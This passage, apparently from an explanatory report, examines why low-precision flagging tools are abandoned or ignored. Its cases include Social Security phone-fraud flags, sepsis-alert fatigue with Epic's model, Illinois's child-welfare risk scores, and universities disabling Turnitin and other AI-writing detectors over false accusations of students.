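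Even flagged cases can remain unresolved. The Social Security Administration had a separate tool for phone requests to change direct deposit details, which flagged more than 20,000 Social Security numbers in about four weeks. A spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that up to 72 per cent of the people flagged never resubmitted their request, and took this as a strong sign that many of the attempts were not legitimate (*SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud*, 2025). The article pointed out that some may have been real customers who gave up. If an agency counts them all as fraudsters, it will overestimate the tool's precision, and the error will grow as the tool discourages more honest people.

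### When low precision is acceptable

A tool with low precision can still be useful. Checking its flags is worthwhile when precision is higher than c divided by B, where c is the effort of checking one flag and B is the benefit of catching a real case, measured in the same units. A guard who spends two minutes checking a bag may reasonably accept hundreds of false alarms for each gun found.

A second check can also raise precision quickly, because real cases are much more common among those already flagged. In Axelsson's medical example, a positive result raises the chance of illness from 0.01 per cent to about 1 per cent, and a second positive from an equally good test raises it to about 50 per cent. This works only if the two tests make their mistakes independently, so a second AI detector adds little if it misjudges the same regular prose as the first.

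The burden of the second check varied widely among these tools. In the subway, police searched the people flagged, which the Legal Aid Society considered an invasion of privacy for each of the 118 people wrongly flagged. Telephone claimants might have to travel to a Social Security office, which may be far away and hard for an older or disabled person to reach. OpenAI told users to combine its classifier with other ways of finding out where a text came from, but an instructor cannot determine who wrote an essay just by inspecting it.

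## How staff stop acting on alerts

An imprecise tool is useful only if someone checks its alerts. A nurse who has opened nine false alerts in a row may not open the tenth, and if that one is real, the hospital gains nothing from the tool. Hospital staff call this alert fatigue, and it is a common reason tools fall out of use.

Automation researchers were already using the word "disuse" in 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four ways people deal with automated systems. Use means choosing to switch a system on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, as when people approve an AI agent's requests by habit. Disuse means neglecting it. Abuse means that designers and managers automate a task without regard for the people who will have to work with the result, which can lead to both misuse and disuse. Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and wrote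 that these often occur because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is.

### False alarms against misses

Psychologists who study alarms distinguish compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (continuing other work while the alarm is silent). False alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to control a drifting target on a screen while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key if the gauge's value left a safe range. The range changed every 30 seconds. After practice, each student did 80 of these half-minute trials, and the gauge went out of range in 40.

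One group had no help, and another had a spoken alarm that was always right. A third group's alarm sounded for all 40 failures but also in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms took 1.9 seconds on average to report a failure, compared with 0.9 seconds for those whose alarm missed failures, 0.8 for those with no alarm, and 0.4 for those with a perfect alarm. The group with false alarms was also worse than the group with no alarm at telling failures from normal readings, even though its alarm caught every failure.

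These students still responded to the alarms, agreeing with 93 per cent of the true ones and 35 per cent of the false ones. Dixon and colleagues think they were slower because they checked the gauge before answering. They also steered worse before any alarm had sounded, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge instead of leaving it to the tool. False alarms had therefore reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. One possible reason is that people notice a false alarm immediately but may never notice a miss, so false alarms damage their trust in the whole tool more.

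The experiment had only eight students in each group, and failures were far more common than fraud or gunfire usually is. Of the bad alarm's 72 alerts, 40 were correct, a precision of 56 per cent, which many real tools do not reach. The students could also earn bonuses and had only one gauge to check. The experiment is good evidence that false alarms slow people down and distract them from other work, but it does not show when busy staff give up checking altogether.

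Rice and McCarley reported the same pattern in 2011, but in another experiment, misses also made people slightly less willing to act on an alarm. The results differ on misses, but all three experiments found that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance.

### Losing confidence after one mistake

People may also give up on a tool that makes fewer mistakes than they do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people could earn money from their own predictions or a statistical model's. In the first, 361 participants used application data to predict how well business students had done. Some participants first saw the model make 15 predictions, some made 15 themselves, some saw both sets of results and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their bonus for the next ten students.

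The model was more accurate in all five experiments. In the two that asked people to rank US states by airline passengers, the participants' average error was nearly twice the model's. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The 741 participants who saw both the model's results and the human ones were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 610 of them had seen it do better. Seeing human errors did not put people off human predictions in the same way.

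Prahl and Van Swol also found, in 2017, that people relied less on an algorithm's advice after it made an error, according to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024). By contrast, *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes experiments by Logg and colleagues in which people followed identical advice more readily when it came from an algorithm than from a person. These results can be compatible. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had not yet seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in human forecasts, but this difference disappeared once they saw its errors. Staff may therefore trust a new tool at first and lose that trust as they see its errors.

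*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* notes that distrust also tends to be stronger among experts. Most people who receive flags at work are experts of some kind. But the laboratory model was better than the people using it, and many oversight tools are not. Staff who stop trusting a tool that is usually wrong aren't making the mistake the experiments measured. The participants also had to accept or reject the model for every round, whereas a caseworker can treat a score as one piece of evidence among several.

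*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) argues that workers may override an algorithm to appear skilled, an explanation that does not depend on psychological bias. If everyone used the algorithm efficiently, only highly skilled workers would ever override it. Overriding it would then be a sign of skill, which gives less skilled workers a reason to do it too. This argument is theoretical, and staff in a hospital or a child-welfare agency may have the opposite incentive. A caseworker who dismisses a high score will find that hard to defend if the child is later hurt, so some staff may keep responding to flags as a formality after they stop believing them.

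### How many reviewers a tool needs

Staff can also stop acting on flags because there are too many. In an invented example, an agency receives 2,000 cases a day and its tool flags 5 per cent of them. Each flag takes 15 minutes to review, and each reviewer has six hours a day for this work.

reviewers needed = (cases per day × share flagged × minutes per review) / minutes per reviewer per day

That gives 2,000 × 0.05 × 15 / 360, or about 4.2, so the agency hires five people. The table shows what happens if the share of flagged cases doubles and the agency hires no one else.

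| | 5 per cent flagged | 10 per cent flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flags per day | 100 | 200 |
| Hours of review needed | 25 | 50 |
| Reviewers needed | 5 | 9 |
| Flags that five reviewers complete | 100 | 120 |
| Flags left over each day | 0 | 80 |

After 20 working days, 1,600 flags are waiting. The team would need more than 13 days to clear them even if no new ones arrived.

The extra flags can also reduce the number of real cases the agency finds. Suppose 20 of the original 100 flags were correct and all the new ones are false. Precision falls from 20 to 10 per cent. Five reviewers who pick flags at random now reach 60 per cent of them, so they find 12 real cases a day, down from 20. They could review every flag by spending nine minutes on each instead of 15, but then they might miss some of the real cases.

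A medical alert that nobody answers in time is no better than no alert. It can't wait two weeks in a queue the way a benefit claim can, although the claimant may suffer from that delay.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records to hospitals, released a model that predicts sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

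In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses reported getting too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether the number of alerts had risen at Michigan and three other health systems. They counted at most one alert per patient per day.

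| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9 per cent | 21 per cent |

Alerts at the 24 hospitals rose by 43 per cent, although the number of patients fell by a third. A nurse with five patients would have gone from about one alert every two days to one every day. Two weeks later, the hospitals were producing 1,504 alerts a day.

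The nurses were therefore right that alerts had increased, but the additional alerts were not necessarily false. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. The researchers point out that even correct alerts can disrupt care when staff are short. Hospitals had also built many of their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections, so the prescribed response might not have suited a patient with COVID-19.

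In 2021, another team led by Wong published an external validation of the model's accuracy, meaning a test by people other than the developer. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases and that 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so it flagged 2.75 patients for every patient who had sepsis. If 6 per cent of patients had sepsis, roughly the rate that the University of Michigan recorded a few years later, the model would have flagged about 16 per cent of all patients.

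In the same validation, the model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Results elsewhere ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, so a hospital could not predict how well the model would perform there from another hospital's results.

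Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one's was between 0.65 and 0.84. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, precision was between 13 and 26 per cent for the new version and between 7 and 14 per cent for the old. The new version is better, but at that threshold 74 to 87 per cent of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

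Even the new version's results may overstate how well it works. Alerts can prompt doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make some alerts look correct whether or not the patient had sepsis. The researchers also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable without one. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60 per cent of the rest means catching about 42 per cent of the total.

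Precision per patient also understates the work, because one patient can pass the threshold many times. If every score above the threshold counts as an alert, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. In a paediatric intensive care unit in Michigan, 54 per cent of 895 automated sepsis alerts over three months were repeats, according to *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*. A hospital can reduce the volume by silencing further alerts on a patient for eight hours after the first, but this does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

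*Alert to Action* reports that staff at 14 hospitals run by Ochsner Health acted on 8.7 per cent of sepsis alerts in March 2022 and 12.2 per cent in September, after the number of alerts had fallen. That put Ochsner in the top tenth of Epic's customers, so staff at most of the others acted on an even smaller share.

A low response rate does not prove that staff have stopped using the alerts. If only about 12 per cent of alerts are correct, a nurse who carefully checks every alert might act on about 12 per cent of them, but so might a nurse who responds to every eighth alert without looking. To tell the two apart, an institution needs to know whether they acted on the correct alerts.

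### Rapid Safety Feedback in Illinois

The Illinois Department of Children and Family Services used a predictive risk score called Rapid Safety Feedback from 2015 to 2017. Eckerd Connects, a Florida non-profit, ran it with the company Mindshare Technology. When someone reported suspected abuse to the department's hotline, the software gave the child a score from 1 to 100. According to the department's public statements, the score rated the child's risk of being killed or severely injured in the next two years.

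*DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017) quotes a *Chicago Tribune* report that the alerts had "alarmed and overwhelmed" caseworkers. According to figures the *Tribune* obtained through a records request, more than 4,100 children received a score of 90 or higher, and 369 children, all under nine, received 100. If the scores were literal probabilities, at least 3,690 of the children who scored 90 or higher would be expected to die or suffer serious injury within two years.

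Eckerd Connects rejected that reading in its *Response to Chicago Tribune story*, saying that a score showed how closely a child's case matched past cases of death or severe maltreatment. It said the wording on the department's website had been confusing until Eckerd corrected it, and that 4,100 was less than 3 per cent of the more than 150,000 cases it had analysed over two years.

That comes to about eight high scores per working day for the whole state. A specialist team could probably have reviewed that many. Eckerd had recommended giving the scores to experienced staff trained on the model, not to front-line caseworkers. A caseworker who reads that a child has a 90 per cent chance of dying or being badly hurt can hardly put the case off. The choice of who received the scores, and how those people interpreted them, may have contributed as much to overloading staff as the number of scores.

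The software also missed children who died. Semaj Crosby, aged 17 months, died in April 2017 after at least ten department investigations and had never received a high-risk score. Sunshine State News' *Illinois Dumps George Sheldon's 'Failed' Predictive Analytics Program* (2017) also describes the case of Itachi Boyle, aged 22 months, who died a month later after eight investigations.

The department's records were partly at fault. The Associated Press (2017), summarising the *Tribune*'s findings, reported many data-entry errors in two of the missed cases. The software also failed to link many children's investigations to those of their siblings or of other adults in the same home. The department considered seeking a change in the law to let it keep records of unproven allegations. Eckerd argued that better data would have produced different results, which is plausible but untested.

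In December 2017 the department's director, Beverly Walker, announced the end of the $366,000 programme because it "didn't seem to be predicting much", so her stated reason was the missed cases, not the false flags. The Chronicle of Social Change, a child-welfare news site, picked out three factors from the *Tribune*'s account: the flood of alerts, the missed deaths and the contract itself. As a new director, Walker had little reason to defend the contract. Her predecessor, George Sheldon, had awarded it without competitive bidding and had left in June. In July, state inspectors concluded that treating the deal as a grant, which avoided the bidding rules, was mismanagement.

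The published figures are too limited to show whether Walker was right about the tool. The two deaths it missed do not show how many endangered children it identified, and nobody can calculate its precision without knowing what happened to the 4,100 children with high scores. There is also no direct evidence that caseworkers ignored the scores, only that the scores overwhelmed them. Missed cases decided the matter here, whereas false alarms mattered most in the laboratory, where students noticed them more easily than misses. In child welfare, a missed case can lead to a child's death that is reported in the newspaper, while a false flag may lead only to an extra visit that few people hear about.

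### Why some ignored tools stay switched on

A contract can continue after staff stop using the tool. In Plainfield, the police paid for a second year of Geolitica although officers hardly ever followed its predictions. For a contract to end, somebody with the power to end it has to notice the disuse or hear staff complain, and have a reason to act. Nurses at the Michigan hospital complained during an emergency, and the hospital could stop the alerts without dismantling anything else. In Illinois, a change of director and a procurement scandal coincided with children's deaths.

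Michigan's decision to pause the alerts was also easy to reverse. Wong and colleagues report that the university had resumed sending alerts from the original model before replacing it with the second version in November 2024.

In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of its sepsis model for live predictions, but more than 100 organisations still used the first, three years after the better one came out. That figure doesn't show whether their staff respond to the alerts. A model built into a hospital's existing records system is easy to leave running, and managers are uncomfortable removing a sepsis warning because a patient might later die without one.

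Hospitals may also have a good medical reason to keep imprecise alerts. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19 per cent lower risk of death where emergency departments had introduced various kinds of sepsis alerts. The alerts may not account for the whole difference, since hospitals that introduce them may improve their sepsis care in other ways at the same time.

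Staff can neglect a helpful tool too. Years before Rapid Safety Feedback, the same Illinois department had an assessment tool that researchers linked to lower rates of repeated maltreatment. Caseworkers underused it, especially when closing cases, when it worked best, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Illinois failing to meet guidelines for child welfare, study indicates*. The department kept the tool anyway. Low use alone was therefore a poor guide to whether a tool was worth keeping.

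When Walker ended Rapid Safety Feedback, the department kept the case-review training Eckerd had provided. Sunshine State News reported that 15 staff and three supervisors with that training were looking for the highest-risk families among about 2,700 already receiving services at home. The list is fixed at about 180 families per staff member and does not grow when a score passes a threshold.

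## AI-writing detectors at universities and the students they wrongly flagged

Between 2023 and 2026, universities in North America, Australia and South Africa switched off AI-writing detectors, and most of them named false flags as a reason. While a wrong sepsis alert takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, a student has to answer a charge of cheating if an instructor believes a false flag.

### How a detector scores text

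A detector scores how closely a finished text resembles AI writing, with no record of how the student wrote it. Many early detectors measured perplexity, or how hard it is for a language model to predict each next word. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity because models favour likely words. Some detectors also measure burstiness, or variation from sentence to sentence. According to the research group Epoch AI, GPTZero relies on these two measures, while Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers trained on large numbers of human and AI texts to distinguish between them.

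People can write predictable prose too. The *Advisory* (2026) from a working group at Canada's Mount Royal University recommends against detectors. It lists several groups at risk of being wrongly flagged: students with a narrower English vocabulary, students writing in a technical style, and neurodivergent students whose prose is formal and regular.

Instructors can easily misread the percentage a detector gives them. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), on the mathematics of detection, gives the example of a paper rated "98% AI-generated", which could mean either the chance that the student used AI or the share of the text that looks AI-like. Turnitin's percentage is the share of the text, according to Australian Catholic University's guidance for staff, *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, so a score of 84 per cent does not mean an 84 per cent chance that the student cheated.

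### Turnitin's launch and the removals that followed

Many universities got Turnitin's AI detector without asking for it, so their first decision about it was whether to get rid of it. In April 2023 the company added it to the plagiarism software they already used, with less than 24 hours' notice and at first no way to switch it off, according to Vanderbilt University. The University of British Columbia nevertheless kept it off from the start.

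Vanderbilt tried Turnitin's AI detector for several months and disabled it in August 2023. Turnitin had claimed a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers in 2022, so it estimated that the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. The university also complained that Turnitin had explained little about how the detector worked, beyond referring to patterns common in AI writing.

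Oregon State University switched the detector off a month later. In *Turnitin AI Detection Disabled* (2023), its staff reported that false positives were particularly common among students whose first language was not English, but published no figures.

The Australian National University and Canada's Western University followed in January 2024. The University of Waterloo, also in Canada, stopped using the detector in 2025. In tests by its staff, the detector more than once rated human-written text as 100 per cent AI-generated, according to *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025). The university also cited the price, which it had to pay in US dollars. The University of Cape Town (2025) stopped using the score on 1 October, arguing that unreliable scores put student trust and academic fairness at risk. Curtin University in Western Australia disabled the detector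 from 1 January 2026. It told students in its *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) that the change was about trust and clarity, and did not mention errors.

### From score to accusation at Australian Catholic University

In its guidance, Australian Catholic University (ACU) told lecturers to treat a flag as a first sign and to attach other evidence before referring a student, especially if the detector's score was under 20 per cent. Some of the evidence it suggested was strong, such as invented references. It also suggested an absence of typing errors, which a careful student's paper would show too.

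Practice seems to have been different. In *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, a report for Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, Bergin (2025) described the cases of several students whom ACU later cleared. Madeleine, a final-year nursing student, was on a placement and applying for jobs when she received an email headed "Academic Integrity Concern". The misconduct board asked her for a written explanation. ACU took six months to clear her, and during that time her transcript read "results withheld". She believes this is part of the reason she did not get a graduate position.

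Turnitin's report attributed 84 per cent of a paramedic student's essay to AI. When the student asked for further evidence, the university sent a copy of the same essay without the highlighting. The student submitted dozens of pages to show how they had produced the essay. Integrity officers had also emailed students asking for handwritten and typed notes and internet search histories. The student pointed out that the officers had no search warrant, but said people comply when the alternative is paying to repeat a unit.

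The burden of proof moved to the student partly because of the kind of evidence a detector produces. In a plagiarism case, the university can show the copied source, and the student can dispute the match. An AI score comes with no source document that either side can check. The student holds most of the other evidence about who wrote the paper, such as drafts, notes and browsing records, and a student who kept none of it has little to offer. Mount Royal's working group concluded that a score cannot meet the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in Canadian misconduct cases. Some students take the dispute to court, as in *Newby v. Adelphi*.

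ACU's deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, told the ABC that the university had immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. The ABC's documents indicate that staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone. Both accounts could be accurate if staff opened cases based only on a score and the university later dismissed them, but a wait of several months is hard to reconcile with "immediately". Broadley acknowledged that investigations had been too slow, expressed regret and said the university no longer asked for search histories.

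The number of students affected is much less certain than the headlines suggested. NDTV's *Australian University Caught Using AI To Wrongly Accuse Students Of Cheating* (2025) put the number of wrongful accusations at nearly 6,000. That figure, which the ABC took from internal documents, is the total number of misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90 per cent of which concerned AI. Broadley called the figures "substantially overstated" and said the university had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigation.

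A quarter of 6,000 is 1,500, but that is not the number of false flags either. It includes referrals unrelated to AI, and the university may have dismissed some cases for weak evidence rather than because the student was innocent. It also leaves out students the university wrongly found guilty.

The published figures conflict. Broadley said that about half of confirmed breaches involved AI. If ACU confirmed every referral it did not dismiss, there were 4,500 breaches, and about 2,250 of them did not involve AI. But if 90 per cent of referrals were about AI, only 600 were about anything else. A smaller total would not remove the conflict, because all these numbers would shrink in proportion. Either the 90 per cent figure is too high or many referrals were neither dismissed nor confirmed.

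Australian Catholic University (ACU) turned the detector off on 17 March 2025. In its notice to staff, the university called this a "pilot" (Australian Catholic University, 2025). According to the internal documents, it had known about problems with the detector for more than a year.

### Washington State's 1,485 false flags

Washington State University published more figures than most universities when it cancelled its contract in February 2026. In his memo to instructors, Davis wrote that Turnitin had analysed 148,547 assessments at the university in autumn 2024. He reasoned that even at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector had probably wrongly flagged almost 1,485 of them.

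The false positive rate applies only to papers that students wrote themselves, so this estimate assumes that nobody handed in AI writing. That assumption was safe for Vanderbilt, because its papers were from 2022 and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, but it was no longer realistic by late 2024. According to InDaily's *More than half of university assignments use AI. How should unis respond?* (2026), Turnitin found some AI use in 53.6 per cent of the work that Australian students submitted between October 2025 and April 2026, and 10 per cent of submissions were more than four-fifths AI-written.

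The estimate would fall to about 1,340 if 10 per cent of Washington State's papers had been AI-written, and to about 690 if 53.6 per cent had been. These shares come from another country, a later period and Turnitin's own detector, so they show only the rough size of the correction. The false-positive rate is at least as uncertain, and doubling it would double every estimate. Davis reported that Turnitin claimed a rate of 1 to 2 per cent, citing a law library's web guide, and added that other studies had found higher rates.

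His second figure comes from the university's hearing boards. Between 2023 and 2025, 33 per cent of their cases about improper AI use ended with a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had submitted only a detector result. The boards rejected these cases for lack of evidence, without establishing who wrote the papers, so the figure does not measure the detector's errors, though it is sometimes read that way. Some of these students may have used AI, and the other two-thirds of cases may include students who did not. Davis did not say how many cases there were, so a third could mean a handful of students or hundreds.

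The university already had a rule against relying on the detector alone, but somebody broke it in a third of these cases, so the rule was not enough. The hearing boards corrected these mistakes, but only after the students had gone through hearings.

### The faculty's objections

Some instructors thought the university had blamed the detector for misuse that university rules already prohibited. In a post on the WSU Faculty Senate's forum, they argued that the memo was based largely on cases in which colleagues had broken those rules. Instructors who had followed the rules and treated a flag only as a reason to look further also lost a useful signal when the detector was removed.

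Davis had written of growing distress and anger among students. The instructors also asked how the university had collected this information, how representative it was and whether some colleges were more affected than others. The senate replied, without giving numbers, that the Center for Community Standards had received complaints and found them concerning.

Their most practical objection was that nothing replaced the detector. Courses taught online or built around essays cannot easily switch to supervised exams, and the university was buying more AI products while giving instructors less help in spotting their misuse. The senate conceded that instructors would benefit from more tools for spotting misuse and said discussions were continuing. Davis had advised them to redesign their assessments, though he acknowledged this was hard work.

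The instructors were right that a flag can be useful without being proof. A university that wanted to keep this benefit could have restricted the tool's use instead, for instance by requiring a second piece of evidence for every referral. That would have stopped the weakest cases before a hearing, but it would not have helped a student whose instructor saw a high score and then read ordinary academic prose as a sign of AI. Mount Royal's working group describes this risk. Drawing on a 2026 article by Bassett and colleagues, it explains that formal vocabulary and predictable structure are common in AI text because they were common in the human writing that the models learned from.

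### Accuracy tests from 2023 to 2026

In a widely cited 2023 study of bias, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL English test through seven detectors. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3 per cent of the essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The same detectors flagged almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders used for comparison. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average fell to 11.6 per cent, which suggests that the detectors had been reacting to plain wording.

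*Who Wrote This?* warns that this result may not hold for current detectors. Mount Royal's working group still cited the result in August 2026 as evidence against detectors. The company founder Markus Goldbach did the same three months later in a *Newsweek* opinion piece, *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026).

Newer tests of commercial detectors have found far fewer errors. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used 1,992 human texts from before 2020. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 306 academic abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages written before 2022 by established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Because all these texts were older than ChatGPT, the researchers could treat every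 flag as a false positive.

| Human texts tested | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,992 reviews, blogs, news articles, novel excerpts and résumés | 0 per cent | 0.7 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 306 academic abstracts | 0 per cent | 0 per cent | not tested |
| 495 passages of blogging, fiction and science | 0 per cent | 0 per cent | 4 per cent |

The first two rows use a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the last row uses each detector's own verdict. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 errors in the Epoch AI test were on fiction.

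These results are much better than those of 2023, but they do not settle the question for universities, because none of the three tests included student essays or Turnitin. Turnitin declined to make its service available for Bloomberg Businessweek's comparison of detectors, *Do AI Detectors Work?* A result of zero also leaves room for error. A detector that wrongly flags 0.6 per cent of human writing would still have about a 5 per cent chance of clearing all 495 passages. Across 148,547 human-written papers, a 0.6 per cent rate would mean about 890 wrongly flagged.

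Detectors vary widely in how often they flag human writing as AI. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English writers. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, false positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. After a professional editor corrected the manuscripts, the share flagged by one detector fell from 16.7 to 7.6 per cent, while the share flagged by another rose from 25.2 to 31.6 per cent. One of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports a similar spread in a writers' organisation's test, in which some detectors cleared every human text and others failed on all of them.

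Evidence about autistic writers is weaker. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) tested about 60,000 Reddit posts with a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9 per cent of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5 per cent from general forums. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the detector is long out of date. Park and colleagues appear to have used the same detector, which flagged 93 per cent of the manuscripts in their test. The type of writing may explain part of that gap, but the two teams may also have set up the detector differently.

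Even a low false-positive rate per paper can add up for one student. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram rarely flagged essays written before ChatGPT, but that the rate was higher per applicant than per essay, because each applicant submits several. A student who hands in 40 papers over a degree, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false flag, has a 33 per cent chance of at least one if the errors are independent. If the errors depend on a student's style, fewer students will be affected, but some of them will be flagged repeatedly.

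### Correct flags and wrong accusations

A detector can correctly identify AI's influence on a text even when the student has broken no rule. Karr and colleagues had an AI model polish their abstracts and ran the results through two detectors. Pangram flagged 64 per cent of the polished older abstracts and 80 per cent of the polished recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 per cent. Many universities permit some help with language, but a detector's score does not distinguish a polished paper from one that AI wrote from scratch. Karr and colleagues asked the model to do more than correct grammar, however, so lighter editing might produce fewer flags.

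The detectors also flagged some recent abstracts that the researchers had not altered. Pangram flagged 2 per cent of the chemistry abstracts and 27 per cent of the theology abstracts. Karr and colleagues suspect that it responds to the long words and academic vocabulary common in the humanities. But it flagged none of the theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so style alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Theologians writing more recently may have used AI more often.

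The same ambiguity affects Turnitin's Australian figures. CQUniversity's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* stresses that a high score does not show whether a student broke university rules. In 2026 the University of New England, in Australia, introduced a system that lets students use AI freely in ordinary coursework and certifies what they know through assessments held under controlled conditions. It switched its detector off on 18 February because it no longer needed one, even one that never made mistakes.

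### Why removals continued as detectors improved

Universities removed Turnitin's detector, but most of the detectors that did well in independent tests came from other companies. A university unhappy with Turnitin could have bought Pangram, but it would have had to sign a new contract and send student papers to another company. Vanderbilt raised privacy concerns about this in 2023, and Dalhousie University in Canada says provincial privacy law and its own policy bar it from submitting student work to any AI detector.

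Low precision is a less convincing explanation for why universities abandon AI-writing detectors than it was for telephone fraud or subway weapons, because AI writing is not rare. Bassett and colleagues used the example of a detector with a true positive rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Fewer than half of its flags would be correct only if less than about 1.1 per cent of papers were AI-written. If 10 per cent were, about 91 per cent of its flags would be correct. An instructor with 11 flagged papers would then have, on average, one by an honest student and no reliable way to tell which.

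Universities disagree about whether a false positive rate of about 1 per cent is acceptable. Mashabane (2026), in *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools*, asked nine South African universities about their policies. North-West University still used a detector and defended it by citing a false positive rate below 1 per cent, almost the same figure that Davis used to justify dropping one. North-West requires a lecturer to verify each flag, but Washington State had a similar requirement on paper. North-West emphasised how useful a first indication was, while Davis emphasised how many students might have to defend themselves.

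Universities may also have followed each other's example. Davis began his case by naming six other research universities that had rejected the detector for integrity cases. The University of the Free State in South Africa referred to growing international concern when it announced that it would stop using detectors from 1 July 2026 (du Toit, 2026). As more universities drop a detector, those that keep it have more to explain when a student complains. This may also be how findings from 2023 influenced decisions in 2026.

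Detectors improved on false positives, but Karr and colleagues and Epoch AI both found that they miss a good deal of AI text when someone has taken steps to disguise it. A university may therefore worry that a detector mainly catches students who don't try to hide their use of AI, including those who believe it is allowed. Hanelie Adendorff, an adviser at Stellenbosch University, told Mashabane that detectors create "an enforcement illusion". Stellenbosch dropped Turnitin's detector at the end of 2025.

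Nobody has published a count of how many universities have removed their detectors. AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) suggests a broad movement away from them, but a university that keeps its detector has little reason to announce it. Of the nine universities Mashabane asked, three had dropped detectors, one had never used them and five said detectors still had some role.

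### Turnitin's licence to use student papers

In 2026 some universities left Turnitin for a reason unrelated to accuracy. Arcadia University in Pennsylvania, however, tested the detector in the spring, held 13 workshops on it and announced that it would keep it for the next academic year. The university encouraged instructors to use the score as a starting point for a conversation with the student.

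Arcadia's lawyers then objected to new contract terms. According to the university, the terms gave Turnitin a permanent licence to use student papers to develop its products, including AI products, and Arcadia could not revoke the licence even after leaving Turnitin. The university suspended the detector in June. Staff had examined the detector's accuracy and decided in its favour, so this is a clear case of a university abandoning a detector for a reason other than false flags.

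The University of Southampton, in England, decided to stop using Turnitin altogether, including the plagiarism checker that most other universities kept. Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students' work to train AI* (2026) reports that the university will not renew its contract after the 2026–27 academic year. Southampton understood that Turnitin had postponed the new terms but still planned to return to them.

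Turnitin denied using student work to train Clarity, its writing tool with an AI assistant, but said it may use anonymised submissions to improve its detection and assessment tools. Its existing agreement gave it a permanent licence to papers from outside the European Union, but only to provide and improve its services. The dispute is therefore mainly about what the company may build with the papers. Improving a detector requires real student writing, so a company trying to reduce false flags may need more of the data that universities are reluctant to hand over.

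### Suspicion without a detector

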